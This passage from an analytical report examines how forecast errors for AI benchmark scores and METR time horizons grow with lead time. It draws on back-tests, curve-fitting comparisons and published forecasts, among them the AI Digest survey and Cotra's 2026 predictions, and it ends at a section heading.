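When the lead time equals the length of the record (τ = m), scatter and slope contribute equally to the error. At much shorter lead times, scatter dominates and the error grows with the square root of the lead time, so looking four times as far ahead doubles it. At much longer lead times, the slope dominates and the error grows in proportion to the lead time. A longer record reduces only the slope's contribution, so even with an endless record, the error after eight quarters would be 0.85 logits.

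The result depends heavily on the assumption that random steps have lasting effects on scores. If scores instead scattered around a fixed line with the same quarter-to-quarter variability, a least-squares line through nine quarterly scores would have a typical error of 0.26 logits after one quarter and 0.40 after eight, a third of the figure in the table.

Real benchmark scores contain both kinds of noise. Luck in a test run affects only that model's score, while a better training method also raises the scores of later models. On GPQA Diamond, the straight line that missed the arrival of reasoning models was still about 13 points too low nine months later, as it would be after a lasting jump in scores. Epoch AI's published intervals for its capability index are based on scatter around a fixed line, so they widen slowly. The 90% interval for a new record is 8.0 points wide on 9 June 2026,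 the date of the last record in the data, and 10.1 points wide on 1 January 2027.

### The same law in other technologies

The frontier series of most benchmarks are too short to test this formula. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They used the logarithm of the cost in place of the logit. For each technology and each possible cut-off year, they estimated the slope from the five latest yearly changes and forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts.

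Because σ differs between technologies, they divided each error by the σ estimated at the cut-off. Estimating σ from only m steps adds uncertainty, which raises the expected squared error by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five steps and 1.4 for eight.

Errors grew with lead time as τ + τ²/m implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to steps that are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their corrected version, in which each year's step includes 63% of the previous year's random shock, fits well over the whole 20 years. In the example with m = 8 and σ = 0.3, the correction leaves the error after one quarter at 0.32 logits but raises the error after eight quarters from 1.20 to 1.58. The range around 50% widens to 17% to 83%.

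However, they chose the 63% to match the forecast errors. When they estimated the correlation directly from the cost series, they got about 25%, which was too low to explain the errors. Some of the 63% may therefore reflect something else, such as occasional changes in the trend.

Such changes occur in the data, but Farmer and Lafond judge them too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Forecast errors fell as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if the slopes were stable. Had the slopes drifted a lot, the older years would have made the forecasts worse. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant tendency to forecast too high or too low. Beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than predicted.

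Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. A line fitted across technologies gives a σ, the size of a typical random step, of about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year and about 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year. In both cases, a typical random step equals about a year of progress. Fast progress in AI therefore doesn't by itself make dates easier to forecast.

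There are good reasons not to apply the numbers directly to AI. More than half of the 53 series are chemicals, and costs have no equivalent of a benchmark's 100% ceiling. Farmer and Lafond also selected the series with hindsight. They dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the improvement was not statistically significant over the full series, which a forecaster at an early cut-off could not have known. The shape of the growth in errors does carry over, as does the warning that assuming independent steps gives intervals that are too narrow.

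Adding a second forecasting method may help less than expected. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, the input used in Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two errors had the same sign and a similar size. Benchmark forecasts based on release date and on training compute probably share errors in the same way, because compute has grown over time. Agreement between them is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

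### Logits, percentage points and months

A forecaster can express the same error in logits, in percentage points or in time. For small errors, the conversions are

error in score ≈ p(1 − p) × error in logits

error in time = error in logits / slope

where p is the forecast score as a fraction. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve. It is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. An error of 0.2 logits is therefore worth 5 points in the middle of the scale and less than half a point near the top. The time it represents doesn't depend on the score at all.

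This can make long forecasts look better than short ones. In the next table, a benchmark score is 50% today and rises by 0.4 logits a quarter, with the same m and σ as before. The ranges again contain about two thirds of outcomes.

| Quarters ahead | Forecast (%) | Range (%) | Width (points) | Error in time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 to 67 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 69 | 58 to 78 | 20 | 3.6 |
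| 4 | 83 | 70 to 91 | 21 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 96 | 88 to 99 | 11 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 99 | 96 to 99.8 | 4 | 12.3 |

The uncertainty in months keeps growing the further ahead the forecast reaches, but the uncertainty in points peaks about a year ahead and then shrinks, because nearly every plausible path gets close to the ceiling. A tester who reports only RMSE in points could therefore conclude that this method works better at three years than at three months.

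The same effect appears in the GPQA Diamond back-test. The line fitted to the logit was 8.4 points too low after about three months but only 2.7 points too low after twelve. In logits, these errors are 0.45 and 0.21, which put the forecast 3.2 and 1.5 months behind at the fitted pace of 1.68 logits a year. So the error did shrink, but by about half rather than the two thirds that the errors in points suggest.

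Dividing by the slope works for small errors, but when the slope itself is uncertain, dates are more likely to be very late than very early. In the example, the benchmark needs 2.2 logits to go from 50% to 90%, which takes 5.5 quarters at 0.4 logits a quarter. The slope estimate has a standard error of 0.11. If the true slope is one standard error lower, the benchmark reaches 90% about six months later than forecast, compared with only three and a half months earlier if the slope is one standard error higher.

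METR's time horizon has no ceiling, so forecast errors are naturally measured in doublings, and an error of one doubling shifts a date by one doubling time. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days on its original set of tasks and 131 days on an enlarged set. Going from five hours to one working month (167 hours) takes about five doublings, so the choice of task set moves the forecast date by nearly six months, even if forecasters agree that the pace since 2023 will continue.

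*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, projected a one-month horizon in about mid-2029. To test this date, it randomly perturbed the data 10,000 times and extended the trend each time, which gave an 80% interval about two years wide. It warns that real forecasts will have larger errors than this naive extrapolation.

Converting doublings into dates also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons with a flexible curve linking the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability grows steadily, a horizon will rise quickly through that range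 and then slow down, so a slope measured there would be too steep for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### Eight curves and one change in the trend

When a trend changes, the forecast error becomes systematic. If the frontier jumps by J just after the cut-off and then climbs faster by Δ a year, the old line is too low by J + Δτ after τ years, plus any scatter. Epoch AI's fitted lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were 4.7 index points apart on 12 September 2024, and the gap has grown by 7.8 points a year since. Even a forecast based on the exact non-reasoning line would have been 12.5 points too low a year later, and a longer historical record would not have reduced that error.

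Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves coped best with this change. It used four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. To each measure it fitted these eight curves, listed from slowest to fastest growth:

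| Curve | How it grows |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant pace |
| Separate straight lines | One for reasoning models and one for the rest |
| Line with an optional break | At most one change of slope, placed automatically |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | Time raised to a power above 1 |
| Exponential | Pace rises in proportion to the gains so far |
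| Hyperbola | Reaches infinity on a finite date |

The test used an expanding window. The first cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the capability index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. These dates left at least four or five points for fitting each curve. At each cut-off, Epoch AI calculated the RMSE for the next data point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use six months as the main lead time.

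Epoch AI repeated the exercise with four versions of the data. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the latest record flat until the next and the other by interpolating between records. Without interpolation, a developer that releases models more often would seem to progress faster.

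To check whether the ranking depended on a few models, Epoch AI left out single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was about two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show how fast growth now is. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. It adds that the test could easily have missed a break in the trend because it had only about a year of earlier data.

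Nobody could have used the winning curve to forecast before September 2024, because there were no reasoning models to fit a line to and no reason to divide models in that way. Epoch AI already knew that this distinction mattered when it chose which curves to test. The line with an optional break requires less foresight because its break is fitted to the data, but a break can be detected only after enough later models have appeared. The result is therefore best read as advice for forecasting from 2025 onwards, though it comes from tests that emphasise programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy.

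The "within 12 months" category pools every forecast up to a year ahead, including the easy ones for next month. If errors followed the formula above with m = 8, and outcomes fell 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead, the pooled RMSE would be 24% lower than the RMSE at 12 months. The written report ranks the curves but doesn't give the size of their errors, which appears only in an interactive chart.

### How large the errors were

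Some errors can be calculated directly from the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. Its index has had 18 successive record-holders since GPT-4. The table below compares straight-line forecasts with the record on later dates. Each line was fitted to the records visible at one of four cut-offs, all on the last day of the month. Errors are in index points, and the frontier now rises about 14 points a year.

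| Cut-off | Models fitted | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | All records | −12.8 | −16.5 | −22.9 | −29.1 |
| December 2024 | All records | | −6.3 | −9.6 | −12.8 |
| December 2024 | Reasoning only | | +7.4 | +11.4 | +15.4 |
| June 2025 | All records | | | −2.8 | −4.3 |
| June 2025 | Reasoning only | | | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| December 2025 | All records | | | | −2.2 |
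| December 2025 | Reasoning only | | | | −1.0 |

In the rows that use all records, the error grows with each extra half-year, without a sudden jump. But the cut-off date matters more than the lead time. The six-month forecast from June 2024 was as far off as the eighteen-month forecast from December 2024, and three times as far off as the one-year forecast from June 2025.

The line from June 2024 did badly because it came before the jump to reasoning models and because GPT-4's record had stood for almost a year, which flattened the slope to only 2.3 points a year. It forecast 133 for June 2026, a level that o1-mini passed in September 2024.

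Six months later, a forecaster who had correctly guessed that reasoning models were a new regime would still have done worse than one who hadn't. Only two reasoning models had set records, and a line through those two rises by 23 points a year. By June 2025 five had set records, and the reasoning-only line came within about a point of the record both six and twelve months later. The formula for random steps predicts this pattern. Just after a break there is very little useful history, so m is tiny and errors in the slope dominate the forecast error.

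The single line drawn in December 2024 also did worse than the no-change baseline for June 2025. It forecast 141.2, below the record of 142.7 that o1 had already set, because slow progress in the early years lowered the line.

These errors all involve the same break, so they amount to fewer than ten independent tests. They also rely on Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of the index, which are considerably uncertain for single models. The 90% interval for o1-mini, for example, runs from 133 to 138. Noise of that size could explain an error of 1 or 2 points, but not one of 29.

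Errors can also grow with distance in time when a prediction method does not extend a trend. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted how capable new models were by having other models judge their answers against those of older reference models. This was easier than forecasting because the new models already existed. For eight models from early 2026 on science questions, the average squared error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with ones from early 2025, and 10.39 with ones from 2023. Error also grew with distance when the targets were older than the reference models.

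### Four curves that agree about the past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how much the choice of curve can matter when the data don't determine which curve is right. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model, then fits a line to the horizons. The reanalysis does both at once with a Bayesian model. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on how long people need for it. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line (meaning exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, or a curve that levels off.

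The four curves fit METR's results about equally well, judged by how accurately each predicts a result left out of the fit. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
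| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the farther one. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct. The quadratic's interval for the 125-year threshold ends in March 2032, four months before the straight line's average date.

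Leaving out single results is a weak test of a forecast because the fit still includes other results from the same period. It mostly tests whether a curve passes through the middle of the data, and all four do. A METR researcher replied that scores going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a power law close to it. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, although a single smooth curve fitted a visible bend poorly. Another variant allowed the horizon to become infinite on some date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

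The starting level is also disputed. According to the reanalysis, METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis counted errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold error in the level shifts a forecast date by about 14 months, and a twofold error by about four. This shift stays the same however far ahead the forecast goes, unlike the shift from an error in the slope.

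Nobody can yet check which of the four curves is right, even with METR's current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose latest addition dates from May 2026, states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A one-month horizon is ten times that limit. METR also rejects the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, because early data cannot determine its ceiling.

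### Is there a point at which errors blow up?

The evidence thins out quickly as lead times increase:

| Lead time | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About two months in some rounds | Pimpale and colleagues, six methods on open models | No clear advantage over assuming no progress |
| Up to 12 months | Epoch AI, eight curves on four measures | Separate lines for reasoning models best on three |
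| 3 to 12 months | GPQA Diamond, one cut-off | Line in the logit 1.5 to 3.2 months behind |
| 12 months | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one cut-off | Slightly too low |
| 6 to 24 months | Lines through all records on Epoch AI's index, four cut-offs | 2 to 29 index points too low |
| 1 to 20 years | Farmer and Lafond, costs of 53 technologies | Errors grew as the corrected formula predicts |
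| About 2 to 6.5 years | *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* | No outcomes yet; average dates 10 to 31 months apart |

When the trend is stable, errors grow smoothly with lead time, and none of these results points to a particular lead time at which forecasts suddenly fail. The closest thing to a threshold is the length of the record. A forecast that reaches further ahead than the data reach back depends most on the estimated slope. That threshold is eighteen months for a benchmark with eighteen months of useful scores, but it may be only three months for one whose trend has just broken.

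An individual forecast can still fail abruptly, at whatever point the trend changes. Epoch AI's index had one clear break in the three and a half years covered here. If breaks came at random about once every three years, a six-month forecast would have a 15% chance of running into one, a one-year forecast 28% and a two-year forecast 49%. This rate is little more than a guess because it is based on a single break, but it suggests why average errors can rise gradually even though single forecasts fail suddenly. It also suggests why accuracy at six months is poor evidence of accuracy at two years.

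## Forecasts published in advance and how they turned out

A forecast published before the outcome exists avoids the hindsight that can affect even a careful back-test. Publication also fixes the benchmark, the date and the predicted number, so the forecaster can't quietly drop a bad result. But a one-year forecast takes a year to produce a single result, while a researcher can run dozens of back-tests in an afternoon.

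Published forecasts can still give a skewed picture, because people remember the ones that turned out strikingly right or wrong better than the rest.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid a group of experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU up to four years ahead. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025.

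The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google announced in the last days before the deadline. The published record until then was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been almost 6 points too high if the contest had closed a week earlier. The miss was real, since scores never fell back, but its size depended as much on the timing of one model as on the forecasters' judgment.

### Five benchmarks at the end of 2025

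Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 cover some of the same benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues published theirs in February 2025, predicting Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo. They forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR). On RE-Bench, the code the model starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so a model that outperforms the expert scores above 1.

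SWE-bench Verified and Cybench each have separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast assumes a simple agent with three tools and at most 50 messages, while the high forecast also draws on the best public results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, and the best public agent solved 62.2%. Developers' published records should therefore be compared with the high forecasts. Grading the low forecasts (54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench) would require running the same simple agent with the newer models.

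The other set comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to a general audience. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of that year, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. The table gives both sets, with RE-Bench on its own scale and the other scores in percent. Errors are forecast minus outcome.

| Benchmark | Record when people forecast | Curve fit | Survey median | Outcome | Curve error | Survey error |
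|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 (72 with o3) | 87 | 88 | 80.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 35 | 66 | 62 | 82 | −16 | −20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | | 60 | 72.6 | | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2 (24 with o3) | | 40 | 40.7 | | −0.7 |

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The AI Digest added o3's scores to its survey several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents based their forecasts on the earlier, lower scores.

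SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark of the five on which the forecasts were too high. Some respondents argued that its coding tasks suit reasoning models and that many laboratories train specifically for it. Others pointed out that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb steeply. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. In its own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so for the curve fit's forecast of 87% to be right, a single model would have had to solve as many problems as all of those models combined.

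Faulty problems probably explain only part of the overshoot. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, whereas separate analyses estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. A lower ceiling would have reduced the forecast by a few points but would not explain why scores stopped at 81%.

Cybench is the largest miss for both. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and from these explanations Epoch AI guesses at two main reasons for the miss. Some respondents said the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought laboratories would avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

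Neither reason explains why the curve fit was 16 points too low, since it did extend the trend and made no allowance for reluctance to publish. Elicitation is a better candidate for a shared cause. The low and high forecasts were only 11 points apart on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, and Pimpale and colleagues thought this was because developers had put much less effort into Cybench. If developers made up for that in 2025, scores would have risen faster than the earlier trend. Cybench also has only 40 tasks, so an error of 16 points is about six tasks.

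Pimpale and colleagues had no high-elicitation results for RE-Bench, so their curve fit's 0.73 is a low-elicitation forecast, while survey respondents forecast the best score. The outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks. If that model had scored 0 on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the curve fit's forecast. The survey's median, which nearly matched the 1.13, would then have been 0.29 too high. However, Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them.

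The OSWorld result shows that a forecast's grade can depend heavily on when someone looks up the outcome. OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% as the best score for 2025 and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the survey's error from about 6 points to about 13.

The median forecast for FrontierMath almost exactly matched the published score. But excluding the faulty problems, the score was about 71%, so a forecast of 40% was about 30 points too low if it referred only to the sound problems.

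### Curve fits and human judgment

Neither approach was clearly more accurate on the three benchmarks that both covered. The curve fit was closer by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and by 4 points on Cybench. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench, but there the curve fit assumed weaker elicitation than the outcome probably reflects. The curve fit's miss on RE-Bench looks small because of the scale. It is 0.99 in logits, using the ceiling of 1.67 that Pimpale and colleagues assumed, which is slightly larger than the 0.85 on Cybench.

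Both did far better than the no-change baseline on Cybench, where repeating the last record would have been 47 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified they did only slightly better if o3's score counts as the last record, since the baseline would then have missed by 9 points. The curve fit for RE-Bench wasn't much better than the baseline either, with an error of 0.40 compared with 0.52.

The two approaches also overlap, because some respondents extended past trends in their heads, which could lead to the same errors as fitting a line. Several RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents hadn't considered the maximum.

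The survey's respondents are not a representative sample of experts. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. One would expect such a group to forecast too high, so its low forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld are more notable. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate overall.

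### OpenAI's risk levels

Survey respondents also forecast the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. For each of four categories, they gave the probability that the level would rise by one step during 2025.

| Risk category | Possible rise | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
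| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

For the three questions with a known answer, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") is 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The respondents therefore did no better here than people with no information, though three questions are too few to say much about whether they forecast better or worse than chance.

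Most of the respondents' error came from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a novel threat or to give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be too hard, and Epoch AI agrees. But they also doubted that models would help non-experts much, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

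These questions are harder to forecast than a benchmark score because the answer depends on a company's decision as well as what its models can do. Respondents had no long series of past levels to extend. They also did worse on revenue, for which past figures existed. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

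### Rival forecasts of METR's time horizon

Forecasters disagree more sharply about METR's time horizon, because an exponential trend and a curve that soon levels off give very different forecasts. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, gave doubling times of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest model it covered, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes.

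Eleven days later, Ge and colleagues published a rival forecast. They argued that growth could soon level off, based on a logistic fit with a midpoint of 6 June 2025. In the data they used, the record models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

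Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and METR published the model's horizon on 20 February, after both forecasts. The table compares the measured horizon with the horizon each forecast implies for the release date.

| Forecast | Starting point | Horizon on 5 February 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | Models up to November 2025 | At most about 3.3 |
| Doubling every seven months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.1 |
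| Doubling every 196 days | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Doubling every 131 days | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7.8 |
| Doubling every 89 days | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 9.4 |
| METR's measurement | | 12.0 |

Every forecast was too low. The logistic curve was off by a factor of almost four, and its ceiling is below the measurement's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had published a value above that ceiling in December 2025, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but that estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with the curve.

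The old seven-month doubling trend did just as badly. For early 2026, it gives practically the same horizon as the logistic curve, because the two diverge only later. The exponential trend correctly predicted that growth would not level off that year, but it badly underestimated the pace. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled about every 97 days.

The three later forecasts looked only ten weeks ahead, and all of them fall inside the confidence interval, so this one measurement can't show which doubling time was best. A March 2026 correction of a modelling error lowered METR's recent horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction, and on the corrected scale the three forecasts would be somewhat lower still.

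The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

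Ge and colleagues proposed a second curve, which multiplies one logistic curve for base models by another for reasoning, with midpoints of 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. It has held up better, largely because it predicted less about this period. Measurements from February 2026 predate the second midpoint, so they cannot test whether growth slows after it. Ge and colleagues presented both curves as a reason to doubt the exponential, which they also consider plausible, and said they did not aim to provide a rigorous forecast.

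*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, forecasts a milder slowdown. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so much faster than everything else.

### Where METR's tasks ran out

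METR's suite has 228 tasks, but few are hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, so the other 26 have estimated times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that no task is longer than 30 hours and finds that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

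With so few long tasks, a few results can change a model's horizon a lot. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate.

Even very easy tasks affect the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, although the change could only improve the model's record. Removing the occasional failures on short tasks made the fitted success curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

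On 7 April 2026, before METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that the model would have a horizon of about 16 hours, based on a line fitted to 14 reasoning models. METR published its result for the model on 8 May and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day. Because the forecast is right at the limit of what METR can measure, it cannot be graded precisely as a test of a capability index.

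METR introduced harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on models' abilities in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and stress that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a slowdown after June 2026, but joining the new results to the old trend is risky because the tasks changed. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

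The trend can also mislead about ordinary work even when it holds on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For 1 September 2026, a conversion from Epoch AI's capability index puts the frontier's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The gap shows that the forecast of METR's measure is a poor guide to messy work inside a company. It doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the two figures come from different kinds of tasks.

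### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026, she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest measured horizon was then about five hours and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. She raised her median because recent growth might have been faster.

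By February she considered the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, half her median for December. She didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would each take a person weeks or months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

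Her new guess follows from a fast but not extreme pace. If the horizon starts at 12 hours on 5 February, the three doubling times from January give 38, 68 and 156 hours by the end of December. Even the slowest comes close to the top of her original range. But starting from the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR found without its public tasks, the slowest pace gives 23 hours, almost exactly her first median. Much of the apparent error therefore depends on a single noisy measurement and on the evidence from outside METR's suite that persuaded her.

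She also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning. A team can split a month-long project into parts much more easily than a one-hour debugging task. If agents can divide long projects too, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger ones, and its horizon could then rise faster than any earlier doubling time implies. She expects this to work only in part, because planning how to divide a large project well may itself take months.

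### The direction of the misses

Most of the forecasts that missed by a wide margin were too low. These include the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and both scores in the 2021 contest, the curve fit for RE-Bench, and every forecast of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. Cotra also judged her own forecast too low.

Other forecasts were clearly too high, especially on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, expected 85% by the end of August 2025. The record that month was about 75%, as a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for progress so fast that METR's horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's measure at the time.

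The starting level may explain some of this pattern. When people made their forecasts, scores on Cybench and OSWorld were between 24% and 35%, and their fastest growth was still to come. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were already between 55% and 72%, closer to the point where growth slows. FrontierMath also started low, but the survey's forecast for it was almost exactly right.

There is less evidence here than the number of forecasts suggests. The five survey results all come from the same year, and the models behind them came from a handful of laboratories. If the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, five errors give only as much information about the average bias as 1.7 independent ones. The curve fits add little because their errors are measured against three of the same outcomes.

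The misses in early 2026 may also share a single cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of that speed-up to AI doing AI research. If the estimate is right, any trend fitted to data from before October 2025 would underpredict later progress for the same reason.

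Grouped by period, the forecasts form about three separate episodes: June 2022, the end of 2025 and early 2026. In each, the forecasts were too low on balance. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, all three episodes would err in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. The size of the errors is better established than their direction. On Cybench and OSWorld, forecasts made about a year ahead missed by 13 to 20 points.

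## What the record implies for forecasts of dangerous capabilities

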